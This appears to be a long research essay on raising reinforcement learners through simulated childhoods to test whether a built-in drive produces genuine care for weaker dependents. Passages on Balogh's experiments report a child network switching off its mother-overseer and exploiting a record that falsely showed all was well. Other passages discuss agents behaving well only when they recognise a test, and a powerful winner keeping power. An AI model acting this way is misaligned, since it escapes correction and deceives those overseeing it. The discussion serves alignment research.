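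An arms race may also teach the wrong skills. In hide-and-seek, whatever one team gains the other loses, so the hiders benefit from locking away the seekers' tools. In a village with the same kind of rules, a learner would benefit from hoarding food and misleading its neighbours. Experimenters can watch for this by recording how often the learner's signals misstate its needs, how many partners can still reach food without its permission, and whether those partners' needs grow as the learner's shrink.

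Competition doesn't always produce skill either. Ye and colleagues gave agents 1 point for attacking another agent and took 0.5 from the victim, and the agents then completed fewer achievements. This may be partly because two agents that took turns hitting each other would both have gained points overall.

The failure most likely to go unnoticed is a generator that varies the terrain but not the relationships. A learner that meets the same three friendly partners on a thousand maps gets a lot of practice moving around but very little forming friendships. To check for this, the experimenter can keep a familiar map and change what one partner wants. If the learner still treats that partner the same way, it has probably learned routines rather than how to understand people.

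### What to vary

Four things seem worth varying in a curriculum for social skill. The examples in the table are suggestions.

| What varies | Early childhood | Later | A test of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' aims | Everyone wants food | One partner wants rest, another wants company | Does the learner offer what the partner wants, or what it would want itself? |
| Conflicts | There is enough for everyone | Two hungry friends and one meal | Can it find a compromise it has never seen? |
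| Group membership | One household | Two camps with different customs, and a friend who moves between them | Does it treat the friend as before? |
| Information | Everyone sees the same things | The learner sees a danger that its friend can't | Does it warn the friend only when the friend doesn't know? |

These tests measure skill, and a manipulative learner might pass most of them. They are still useful because a learner that can't tell what its friend knows may fail to help, however much it cares.

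Most generators start each task with a fresh world, which would end the lasting relationships that a social drive may need. A better generator would keep the same partners and change their circumstances. A friend might fall ill, quarrel with a relative or join a rival group. At first, the generator should change one thing at a time, so that the experimenter can tell which change caused a difficulty.

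### Curricula that aim at cooperation

Adjusting the curriculum until the learners cooperate would make the results hard to interpret, as the experiment with the spheres shows. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier report of that experiment, explains that the software made the tasks harder when transmission was high and easier when it was low, keeping it between about 0.75 and 0.85. The curriculum was therefore partly responsible for the high transmission during training. Better evidence comes from separate tests, in which the agents followed recordings of a person through worlds that the researchers had kept out of training. On the simplest of these, transmission reached 0.85.

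Suppose a generator can set the chance that a neighbour repays a gift. The learner loses 1 unit of reward by giving away a berry and gains 2 if the neighbour repays it. A learner without a social drive will share if the chance of repayment is above 50% and keep its berries if it is below. A generator built to increase sharing will raise the chance above 50%, where learners share with or without the drive, so the generator itself will have selected for the behaviour that the drive was meant to explain.

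Adjusting the difficulty to hold cooperation steady is no better. If the software keeps both groups sharing 70% of the time, the drive will seem to have no effect, even if the learners with it are sharing under much harsher conditions.

A safer method is to develop the curriculum with pilot learners that have no social drive, and to adjust it only for abilities such as finding food and reading signals. The experimenter then fixes the sequence of events and gives it to new learners with and without the drive. Some learners will find it too easy or too hard, but they will all face the same challenges. The sequence should include many occasions when helping brings the learner no payoff, and the generator must not be able to remove them.

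## Running one learner through a whole simulated childhood

Events can build a relationship only if the learner and its partners remember them. Suppose a neighbour steals the learner's dinner at step 900 of a 1,000-step episode. A hundred steps later the environment resets, the dinner is back, and neither remembers the theft. Over many episodes the learner may discover that neighbours tend to steal, but it can't distrust or forgive this particular neighbour. Attachment and reputation can't form for the same reason.

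### What an unbroken life requires

Resets also interfere with learning about the physical world. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can refill resources, undo the agent's changes and rescue it from a bad position, which cuts the link between the agent's actions and what happens later. They also want a continual learner to get no outside signal that its task has changed. An engineer can still store the run in segments, as long as the breaks change nothing for the learner.

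Death should be final in a simulated childhood. In most simulations it is just another reset, as Christov-Moore and colleagues observe. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) describes AgarCL, a test bed without resets, where death has some lasting effect. It is based on the online game Agar.io, in which players are cells that grow by eating pellets and smaller cells. An eaten player starts again small, but whoever ate it keeps the extra mass. In a simulated childhood, the experimenter should also count the dead learners in the results. Otherwise, a drive that makes learners starve themselves for others could look harmless among the survivors.

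The software must not slow down as the simulated childhood goes on. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Jelly Bean World* (2020), an early gridworld for never-ending learning, uses more memory and runs more slowly the further the agent explores. The paper's own gridworld, also called Forager, has a fixed size and wraps around at the edges. Partners' memories can cause the same problem if they grow without limit.

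### Learners that stop learning

A learner can fail over a long life through catastrophic forgetting, when new learning damages old abilities, or through loss of plasticity, when it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

The standard demonstration of the second is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). In one test, networks learned a long series of equally hard tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photographed object apart. They got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. In another test, a simulated ant learned to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its world had changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode.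 At ten steps a second, 20 million steps is about 40 waking days of a childhood.

Many units in these networks had gone inactive, and the connection weights had kept growing. Dohare and colleagues got good results by penalising large weights and using continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few of the least-used units fresh random weights.

Replacing units outright can itself destabilise learning. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) instead pulls each unit part of the way back towards its starting state, and pulls harder on less useful units. They tested this on a simulated ant whose floor became more or less slippery every 20 million steps. Over 400 million steps, it was the only method compared that never collapsed in 15 runs. That is encouraging, but 15 clean runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 18%. The steps were also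 split across 2,048 copies of the world, so each copy ran for only about 195,000 steps, or five and a half hours at ten steps a second. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that pooling experience from many copies hides plasticity loss.

Forager tests agents on a single stream of experience, in which they gather mushrooms whose values change without warning every 250,000 steps. PPO got steadily worse over 10 million steps. Penalising the weights for moving away from their starting values stopped the decline, as did using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The recurrent version performed almost as well as a program that could see the whole map. In AgarCL, however, Mohamed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding memory.

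AgarCL is harder in general. None of three standard algorithms learned to play the full game in 160 million frames. In an easier version, plasticity remedies tended to raise PPO's average score, but no method did well. Agents frozen partway through training kept up their performance for a while and then collapsed, which is further reason not to freeze a learner before testing it. In a simple task, agents followed a trail of pellets about as well as a person, but every algorithm failed once resets were removed, apparently because an agent that lost the trail couldn't find it again. A simulated infant could get lost in the same way, so its caregiver should go and look for it.

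### Remembering people

The usual way to reduce forgetting is rehearsal, in which the learner keeps training on stored experience alongside the new. Storing one small colour picture per step, at 12,288 bytes each, would take about 41 terabytes over a whole childhood. A store of only the latest million steps would cover two waking days, so it would contain no record of a caregiver who left last week. A random sample of one in every thousand steps from the learner's whole life so far would need only 41 gigabytes and still include every year.

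Methods for preserving a learner's plasticity may also make it forget. Meinert and colleagues note that continual backpropagation doesn't explicitly protect abilities the learner isn't currently using. The units that recognise an absent friend might be among the least used, and so among the first to be reset.

If the learner ignores a friend who returns after a year, it may have forgotten the friend or failed to recognise their changed appearance. To find out which, the experimenter can restore the friend's old appearance in a copy of the simulation and see whether the learner's old behaviour comes back. Tests should also continue through each big change in the learner's life, because old skills sometimes drop sharply then and later recover.

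Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want in a continual learner and know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all of them. A designer should therefore run the learner through a full simulated childhood before adding any social drive. Teaching it a new but equally hard skill every simulated year, such as telling which of two unfamiliar plants is edible, would show whether it learns as fast at 17 as at 2.

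### How long a childhood takes to run

A childhood of 3.3 billion steps takes about 9 hours at 100,000 steps a second, 38 days at 1,000, and 3.5 years at 30. The table shows what kinds of world run at roughly these speeds. The rows for drawn faces and video are illustrative.

| World | Steps a second | One childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Forager's gridworld, without learning | Up to 100,000 | 9 hours |
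| A newly drawn face at every step | 1,000 | 38 days |
| AgarCL's pictures, with a learning agent | Under 66 | Over 1.6 years |
| A detailed scene at video speed | 30 | 3.5 years |
| MIMo's body, touch and vision, without learning | About 14 | 7 years |

The AgarCL figure comes from an algorithm called SAC, which took more than seven days to process 160 million frames, making one decision every four frames. The same world ran at 1,163 decisions a second with an agent that acted at random, so most of SAC's time was probably spent on learning. *MIMo* reports that simulating one second of the infant's life takes 0.69 seconds of computing. The MIMo figure assumes ten decisions per simulated second.

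The speed of a run depends mostly on its slowest part. If the world takes 0.01 milliseconds a step and updating the learner's network takes 1 millisecond, speeding up the world will make almost no difference. Updating the network only every tenth step would shorten the run from 38 days to about four, provided the learner can manage with a tenth as many updates.

### What shortcuts may destroy

The dull stretches of a simulated childhood contain information that is lost if designers skip them. Suppose that a learner is distressed for 5% of its waking time. If the software cuts nine-tenths of the calm time, distress will fill about 34% of the waking time that remains, and even a learner with a reliable caregiver will seem to be often distressed. The learner also needs uneventful periods to find out what its caregiver does when it hasn't cried.

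Having the learner make one decision a second instead of ten shortens the run tenfold and still covers all 18 years, but it blurs quick exchanges such as smiles and glances. Compressing the 18 years into two preserves those exchanges but loses most of the repetition. Anything that depends on elapsed time, such as how long a reputation takes to fade, must then be shortened in proportion, but the time the learner takes to forget might not shorten with it.

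Sleep is the safest thing to skip, as long as hunger, weather and the other characters all advance by a night. For any other shortcut, the experimenter should raise a few learners without it and check that they turn out like those raised with it.

### A schedule from infancy to adult life

The 2018 review *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* argues that staged development lets an agent build up skills with less teaching. The ages below are a matter of judgement.

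| Stage | Steps | Body | Partners | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infancy, 0–2 | 370 million | Weak; can't feed itself | A few familiar caregivers | Stays close; caregivers repair most mistakes |
| Juvenile play, 2–12 | 1.8 billion | Grows; finds some food | Mixed-age playmates and experts; younger children from about four | Roams by day; quarrels have lasting effects |
| Adolescence, 12–18 | 1.1 billion | Near full strength; feeds itself | Newcomers and a second camp; caregivers withdraw | Chooses its company; some choices are permanent |
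| Adult life, 18–24 | 1.1 billion | Full strength, then some wear | Old friends and strangers | Nobody supervises or corrects it |

The six adult years add a third to the running time. Six years is a minimum, since early differences may take longer to fade.

Growth makes learning harder because old movements stop working. In AgarCL, a cell of mass 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a cell of mass 25. Small daily changes to the body are probably easier to adapt to than one large change each year. The growing version of MIMo from López and colleagues stops at 24 months, so it covers only the first row.

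Changes of stage should be gradual too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks lost much less plasticity when one task blended into the next than when tasks changed abruptly. The tasks involved labelling images and transforming text, so the result may not carry over to a social world. But a simulation can easily blend stages by raising the share of days under the new rules from none to all over a simulated year. As with the curriculum of social tasks, every learner should follow the same timetable, even if it isn't ready for the next stage.

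### Testing for a sensitive period

Artificial networks can have sensitive periods that nobody designed. According to *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), blurring a network's training pictures early on did damage that persisted after the pictures became sharp. This happened even with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't fully explain it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same effect in far simpler networks. However, *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) suggests that poor sight followed by improvement may help a learner form robust representations of objects.

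*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) offers a template for a test. Its networks received the two halves of each picture through separate pathways. The researchers blurred one half for the first t₀ rounds of training, then removed the blur and trained for another 180 rounds. But raising t₀ also makes the deficit last longer, the same problem as in Bucharest. This design keeps the length fixed and moves the whole deficit:

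| Group | Caregivers stop responding to distress | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | From birth to age 1 | Age 4 | Age 12 |
| Late | From age 3 to 4 | Age 7 | Age 12 |
| Comparison | Never | Ages 4 and 7 | Age 12 |

Both groups take the first test three years after their deficit ends and the second when they reach the same age. With only the second test, the late group might look worse just because it had less time to recover. All groups need the same food and warmth throughout.

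If the early group never forms proper attachments and the late group does, the cause could be a sensitive period for attachment, or the network may have become less able to learn anything. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, which is also when a designer would look for a sensitive period. The experimenter should therefore teach each group an unrelated skill when care resumes. If the early group learns the skill normally but still doesn't attach, the problem is more likely to be specific to attachment.

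### Branching a life

A simulation lets an experimenter save the learner and its world at age 12, say, and run several copies from there under different treatments, which no psychologist can do with a real child. For example, the learner's best friend might move away in one copy and stay in another, with everything before that day identical.

The saved file must include the learner's network, its short-term memory and stored experience, the internal averages its learning algorithm keeps, and the states of every partner and the random number generator. As a check, two untreated copies given the same random numbers should remain identical. Giving them different random numbers then shows how much they diverge by chance alone.

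Branching also saves computing time. Four complete childhoods take 72 simulated years. One childhood that splits into four at age 12 takes 12 + 4 × 6 = 36 years. At 1,000 steps a second, this reduces the computing time from 153 days to 76.

Turning off the candidate drive in one branch tests whether the learner still needs it at 12. Testing whether the learner needed it to become kind requires learners who never had the drive.

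### How many learners

Each independent learner starts from its own seed, a number that determines its initial network and the chance events in its life. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

learners in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of learners that help without and with the drive.

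In the invented example with language-model partners, the drive raised helping from 10% to 45% when partners were indifferent, and detecting that difference takes 22 learners per group. When partners were kind, it raised helping from 50% to 60%, and detecting that smaller difference takes 385 learners per group. Running both groups of 385 on 77 processors would take about four days at 100,000 steps a second and over a year at 1,000.

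Branches don't count as extra seeds. A hundred copies of one learner reveal a great deal about that learner and little about others with the same drive. Pairs of branches from many different learners do help, because the two members of a pair share a history. If the outcome is a score, the number of pairs needed is about

pairs = 7.84 × 2(1 − ρ)/d²

where d is the treatment's effect in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two branches from the same learner. For an effect of 0.5, the experiment needs 63 pairs if ρ is 0 but only 16 if it is 0.75, plus one or two because the formula is slightly optimistic for small samples. The correlation will probably fall as the branches live longer apart, so a pilot study should measure it at the age when the real test will take place.

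## Testing care when the agent outgrows those who depend on it

Most of the partners described so far can help or harm the learner. A neighbour can return a favour, spread gossip or hit back, so even a learner with no social drive has reasons to treat the neighbour well. Those reasons weaken as the learner grows stronger. A dependent is a partner that can't survive or prosper without the learner's help. Once the learner needs nothing from its dependents and has nothing to fear from them, payoff no longer explains why it feeds them. The best time to test a drive meant to produce care is therefore the early adult years, when the learner is at full strength and nobody supervises it.

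Yoshida and Man's coupled agents fed a partner that could do nothing for them, but those agents never grew stronger. The same drive might fail in an agent that had far more power and more rewarding things to do.

### The parent as a model

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known proposal of this kind. Since a keynote speech in August 2025, he has argued that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it relates to people as a mother does to her child. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2025, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." When an interviewer asked whether work on this had begun, Hinton answered, "Not really." He also claims that a caring AI could switch off its care but wouldn't want to.

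AI safety researchers have also discussed recreating the "caring drive" of animal parents, one of the few natural cases in which a stronger agent serves a weaker one. A parent has to recognise its young, keep track of them, protect them from their own mistakes and work out what they need. The drive also works in conditions it didn't evolve in, as when stray cats raise kittens in a modern city.

One suggestion is to reward a simulated agent for its own survival at first, then introduce a baby and make all further reward depend on how long the baby lives. But the agent might learn to lock the baby in a safe box. It would also care for the baby only because that was its only source of reward, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would still care for the baby when doing so competed with its other interests.

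Animal parents also abandon their young when food is short or when starting again looks more promising. Evolution favours both feeding and abandoning offspring because each can leave a parent with more surviving descendants. People would not want an AI to abandon them for that reason, so a test should include famines and a chance to replace a sick dependent with a healthy one.

### What the winner does

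Cannell's simulation proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, ends with a test of this kind. Agents grow up, cooperate and compete in a low-technology world until one of them acquires overwhelming magical powers. The winner can either sacrifice its life to bring back all the others and empower them permanently, or keep power forever and lose the others for good. A well-meaning agent might also seek power, to keep it from one that doesn't mean well, so the test depends on what the winner does afterwards.

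Cannell would also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would choose to live in. Their answers would be a useful check on human judges, who might admire a ruler whose subjects would rather leave. He expects agents to begin selfishly, because seeking influence over their surroundings helps them learn, and to become altruistic by the end of their development, so a poor result in childhood would not count for much.

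Limited computing power could weaken the test by keeping the world small. A small village may be enough to expose an agent that cares about nobody, but it can't show how the agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources may also make the agent less ambitious than it would be in reality. Cannell would save computing power by simulating in detail only what the agents observe, as video games do. He estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at normal speed or faster if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. But agents with so much in common would be a poor test of how each treats outsiders.

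The final choice also gives only one result per world. If the winners in all 20 worlds saved the others, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 worlds, it could still be as high as 3%.

Another objection is that an agent that recognises a test has a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell would keep computers, and even the idea of a simulation, out of the simulated world. He would also avoid religions that promise rewards in an afterlife for kindness, since believers would have a similar selfish reason to be kind. It is easier to keep an agent ignorant of simulations if it starts from nothing than if it is a language model, which has probably read about AI tests. Even without that knowledge, any intelligent agent may suspect that a dramatic choice at the end of the world is a test. Many ordinary opportunities to help, spread over the agent's adult life, would be less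 conspicuous and produce more data.

### Melting Pot's Daycare

Among the existing suites, Melting Pot comes closest to testing care for dependents with *Daycare*, a substrate in which a parent and a child gather fruit. According to the documentation of a PettingZoo version, the parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, but the child can't pick from trees and succeeds on only 30% of its attempts at shrubs. The child needs bananas, but the parent sees bananas as apples, so the two have to settle on a way to get the right fruit to the child. If the child goes hungry for 200 steps, it disappears for 100 steps and then returns near the parent.

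The parent is rewarded for eating fruit only while the child is active, so even a selfish parent benefits from feeding the child. Suppose a parent can eat one fruit every ten steps and the child never feeds itself. A parent that ignores the child can earn rewards during 200 of every 300 steps, which amounts to 20 fruit. A parent that spends 15 of every 200 steps delivering a banana is rewarded for about 28 fruit in 300 steps. Feeding the child benefits the parent as long as deliveries take less than a third of its time.

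A parent that lets the child starve may only be short-sighted. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for 13% of its value, so the parent has little reason to prevent the child from disappearing that far ahead.

Trained agents have had trouble with unfamiliar partners here. *marl-jax* (2023) reports average scores of 66 and 68 for two kinds of agent in the training world. They scored over 100 in one test scenario but less than 1 in the other two. The low scores don't show whether a parent failed to deliver food or a child failed to accept it. *CoDreamer* (2024) gave both players the sum of their rewards, which made the child's meals as valuable to the parent as its own. That suits a study of coordination, but it builds in the concern for the child that a test of care is meant to detect.

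In Daycare, the child never grows up, the parent never becomes more powerful, and a starved child always comes back. To turn it into a test of care, a designer would have to let the parent eat whether or not the child is active, make death permanent, and show the parent when the child is hungry.

### Balogh's mother and child networks

Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his small simulated world, a mother network trains a child network to look after other people, then leaves. People ask for water, and the child must serve each request within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. The child can instead earn a reward by working on its own task, which Balogh compares to playing a video game while somebody asks for a drink.

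Balogh defines harm by rating outcomes, with 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for a poisoning. The child learns to rate each action by the harm it will lead to, including harm one step later. A veto then blocks every action rated below 0.5, whatever reward it would bring. If every action is rated below 0.5, the child has to take the highest-rated one.

In the main test, the mother left after 16 updates. The child moved from a world with two people to one with four, and the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, harm stayed as low as a perfect helper could have kept it.

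A second experiment tested whether further learning would damage the child's judgement. Balogh added a world in which the child answers people in words, one of which is harmful. The networks got the correct judgements from exact models of both worlds rather than from a mother. Further training then pushed each network towards confusing the harmful word with a harmless one, while a safeguard shortened or rejected any update that would have made the network lose a required judgement.

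Balogh ran three protected networks from every possible starting point, for a total of 486 episodes, and none caused avoidable harm. The 270 speech episodes all ended without the harmful word. In 54 of the other 216 episodes, the water was poisoned and there was no time to replace it, so the child had to miss the request. No episode lasted more than two actions. Of three networks without the safeguard, two blocked every action in some situations, and the third allowed the harmful word.

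These results are good evidence that a network can keep a set of judgements while it learns other things, at least in a world small enough to check completely. They are much weaker evidence about care, because the veto enforces the good behaviour. In a comparison of 162 starting points, an agent without the veto caused avoidable harm from 144 of them and earned three times as much reward from its own task. In an earlier test, three of five children without the veto were still poisoning people at the end of the first phase, although they rated the actions correctly. To test whether a drive makes a learner care, an experimenter has to leave out the veto, because with it in place learners would behave equally well whether or not they had the drive.

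The child also did not outgrow anyone in these experiments. Balogh set out to study a mother less capable than her child, but did not measure whether the child was more capable. Raising the child's reward to 60 increased its temptation but not its ability.

Some of the side experiments give more evidence of what power might do. When the child could switch the mother off during its upbringing, it often did so if the reward was 6 for its own task and 3 for helping. The veto protected the people asking for water but not the mother. In another trial, the child gained a way to neglect people while the record showed that all was well. A child that learned from the record used this on nearly every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable harm. A child that judged people's actual condition did not use it to neglect anyone. The ratings also became unreliable when two people could ask at once or the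 water could run out, and both would happen all the time in a simulated village.

### Letting the learner's power grow

A more direct test would raise the learner's power in steps and record when it stops helping. For example, let k be the ratio of the food the learner can gather to the food one dependent can gather. Each act of care lowers the learner's reward by 1, and the dependents return help worth 3/k, because a stronger learner has less use for it. A selfish learner gains 3/k − 1 from each act, while a learner that also values a dependent's relief at 2 gains 3/k + 1.

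| Learner's power (k) | Help returned | Selfish learner's gain | Caring learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.3 |

Both learners help when k is below 3, so an observer cannot infer their motives from their behaviour. Above 3, the selfish learner stops helping, while the caring one continues however strong it becomes.

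That last result assumes that the learner always gives up 1 for each act of care. A more powerful learner could do more with the same hour, so it may give up more by helping. If it gives up k/2 each time, the selfish learner stops helping at about k = 2.4 and the caring one at about 5.2. An experimenter who stopped at k = 5 would see the caring learner still helping and might conclude that it always would. Balogh found the same weakness in penalties for harm. In his world, where serving someone earned 3, a penalty of 10 stopped working once the child's own task earned more than 13. The experimenter should therefore record how much the learner gives up to help at each level of power, and keep raising k until the learner stops helping or its power far exceeds what the drive is meant to withstand.

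Habit may keep the learner helping for a while after k passes 3, so the experimenter should wait until comparison learners without the drive have stopped helping. Because age could also change the learner's behaviour, the experimenter can branch the simulation when the learner becomes an adult and leave k at 1 in one copy.

The dependents must lose the power to punish as well as the power to repay, and no other strong agent should be watching.

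The choice of dependents also matters. A learner might look after an ageing caregiver because of their history together and still ignore a helpless stranger. The caregiver more closely resembles the people who have raised an AI, but most of humanity would be strangers to it. The test should include both, along with a younger child the learner met only after growing up.

### Help that doesn't make others helpless

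A learner that never stops feeding its dependents may still be a bad carer. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that good care supports the other person's growing ability to act independently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will forget how to run their civilisation as machines take over the work. Rousse thinks the loss could be deeper, because if AI makes every choice easy and removes every risk, people may get too little practice at committing themselves to anything and may stop caring about much at all.

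*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* suggests a partial answer: have the AI increase other agents' power to achieve whatever goals they have. An AI with this aim would have a reason to teach people as well as feed them. But people sometimes want things that reduce their options, such as a quiet life or a binding promise, and an AI that aimed only to empower them might push them to give these up.

A drive that rewards only relief can make over-protection more likely, as can rewarding a caregiver only for soothing. In the illustration above, a caring learner at k = 10 gains 1.3 every time it feeds a hungry dependent. It would never give up 5 to teach a dependent to find food, because it would then lose the rewards from feeding it.

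Under the homeostatic formula, the learner loses 2 when a dependent becomes hungry and regains 2 by feeding it. Each meal still leaves the learner 0.7 worse off overall, so teaching is better if the dependent would otherwise need eight or more meals. For the learner to choose teaching, it must give enough weight to future rewards, and the world must allow dependents to learn. An experimenter can offer the learner a direct choice between feeding and teaching, and check which it prefers as its power grows.

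Good care has several parts, and each needs its own measure:

| What good care should achieve | What to record | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents' needs are met | Average need, and the need of the worst-off dependent | The average is low but one dependent is starving |
| They can manage without the learner | Their need during a simulated month after the learner leaves | It rises far more than under an ordinary caregiver |
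| They keep their options | How many places, foods and companions they can reach unaided | The number falls as care increases |
| Their wishes count | How often the learner overrides a refusal, and how the dependent fares afterwards | Overrides are common and don't help |

The second measure is best taken in a copy of the simulation. It is sometimes reasonable for the agent to override a dependent's choice, as when a child refuses to leave a flooding river. An ageing caregiver may never manage alone again, however good the care it receives, so the fair comparison is with equally frail dependents. Someone who can no longer gather food may still be able to choose where to sit and with whom.

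## Checking what a result shows: drives, payoffs and missing ingredients

When a learner with a candidate drive helps its neighbour, the drive may not be the reason. The learner might have helped anyway because it benefited from helping, or it might help only because the simulated world lacks something that would have stopped it.

### When helping pays anyway

Suppose a helpful act gives the recipient a benefit of b = 4 and lowers the helper's own payoff by c = 1. If the two have a 0.9 chance of meeting again, and the recipient then returns the favour, the helper can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 back. A selfish learner that discovers this will help too. We therefore can't infer anything about a learner's drive from seeing it help in this world, which is the simplest form of the payoff confound.

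As with reputation, whether there is a payoff confound depends on how patient the learner is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, helping stops being worthwhile if the favour is returned more than about 127 steps later, so the same world can have the confound for a patient learner but not for an impatient one.

The first control is to raise learners with and without the drive in each of two worlds. In one, partners return help, and the helper gains more than it gave up. In the other, each partner moves away for good after the encounter, so the helper gets nothing back. The table shows what a learner gains by helping, with the drive's coupling weight w set to 0.5. It leaves out the coupled learner's small loss when its partner gives something up to return the help.

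| | Partner may return the favour | Partner never can |
|---|---|---|
| Drive off | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | −1 |
| Drive on | 3.6 − 1 + 2 = 4.6 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Only the right-hand column can reveal the drive, but the left-hand column is a useful check. If learners without the drive don't help even when helping benefits them, they may not have learned how helping works, so their refusal to help in the world where it leaves them worse off means little. If they keep helping in that world, the designer probably missed a reward for it.

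The next control is to make encounters one-off and anonymous, so that neither partner can recognise the other later and nobody else finds out what happened. This can fail in a small group. For example, agents who have just received help might pass it on to the next agent they meet. In a group of three, that agent is the original helper half the time, so the helper gets back 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average. The group needs at least six members before the helper loses on average.

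If the learner still helps, the experimenter can raise the cost, c, until it stops. A coupled learner should help as long as wb is greater than c, so with w = 0.5 and b = 4 it should stop at c = 2. If the experimenter doesn't know w, perhaps because the drive evolved, they can estimate it by dividing the cost at which the learner stops helping by b.

This estimate needs some checks:

- Repeat the test with b = 8. A coupled learner should now stop at c = 4. If it stops at 2 again, it may find giving rewarding regardless of how much good the gift does.
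- Find out where learners without the drive stop. If they keep helping until c reaches 0.5, helping brings a hidden payoff of about 0.5, which the experimenter should subtract before dividing.
- Allow for delay. If food takes 50 steps to relieve the partner, a learner with γ = 0.99 will stop at a cost of about 1.2, and its w will appear to be 0.3.

Researchers may also be able to estimate the strength of a drive from recorded behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale on which an agent scores 0 if it ignores others' welfare, 1 if it values their welfare as much as its own, and below 0 if it wants to harm them. The method assumes that agents act almost optimally, know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A drive that attaches the learner to particular partners would violate the last assumption.

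### Hidden payoffs

Some payoffs come from how researchers run the simulation. A common example is ending the episode when any agent dies. Suppose a learner earns 1 point every ten steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its future rewards are worth about 10 points, and it loses them all if its partner starves. A selfish learner should therefore give up several points to keep its partner alive.

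Yoshida and Man's food-sharing episodes also ended when either agent failed, but their homeostatic reward made this much less of a problem. A well-fed agent's rewards average about zero, which is also what it receives after the episode ends, so a selfish agent had little reason to keep the episode going. Rewarding agents with points for food in the same world would bring back the confound, because a selfish agent could earn more by keeping its partner alive. It is safer to let the world continue after a death.

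Sharing one neural network between several agents saves training time, but it is another source of hidden payoffs, because when the learner becomes more helpful, its partner does too. If each agent helps once, a network whose copies help each other scores 4 − 1 = 3 per agent, while one whose copies don't help scores nothing. If the experimenter keeps the networks that score best, helping will spread without any social drive. Ordinary reinforcement learning from each agent's own reward doesn't favour helping so directly, but a partner that changes in step with the learner may make it easier to discover that help is returned. The two agents in Yoshida and Man's field shared a network but helped only when their needs were coupled, so sharing was not enough to produce help there.

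A team reward gives every agent the group's average reward. In a group of five, if one agent loses 1 by helping another gain 4, each agent receives (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Helping therefore raises the helper's own reward whenever the recipient's gain, b, is greater than the helper's loss, c. Even a small bonus for the group's survival can have this effect if c is low.

Adjusting an experiment until cooperation appears can also produce a false result. If a drive has no effect and the experimenter tests it in 20 versions of the world at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The experimenter should report every version tried, then repeat the promising one with new random seeds. Learners with and without the drive also need the same amount of tuning, or the effect of better tuning may be mistaken for an effect of the drive.

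To search for payoffs that nobody has thought of, the experimenter can take learners without the drive and split each life into two copies. The software forces the learner to help on a certain occasion in one copy and to refuse in the other. If the copies that helped collect more payoff afterwards, helping has some benefit, even if the learners have never discovered it.

### Guilt, envy and evolved rewards

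Researchers had added social rewards to learning agents for years before anyone proposed simulated childhoods for the kind of AI Byrnes describes. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls such a reward intrinsic motivation if it depends on what other agents receive. A common version, altruism, combines an agent's own reward with the group's average reward.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead penalised agents for inequality:

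reward = own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The α term crudely models envy, and the β term crudely models guilt. The comparison uses a running record of each player's recent rewards, because players rarely eat at the same moment. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

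Groups of five agents were tested in Clean Up and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and they never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare. In these versions of the games, a player could give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

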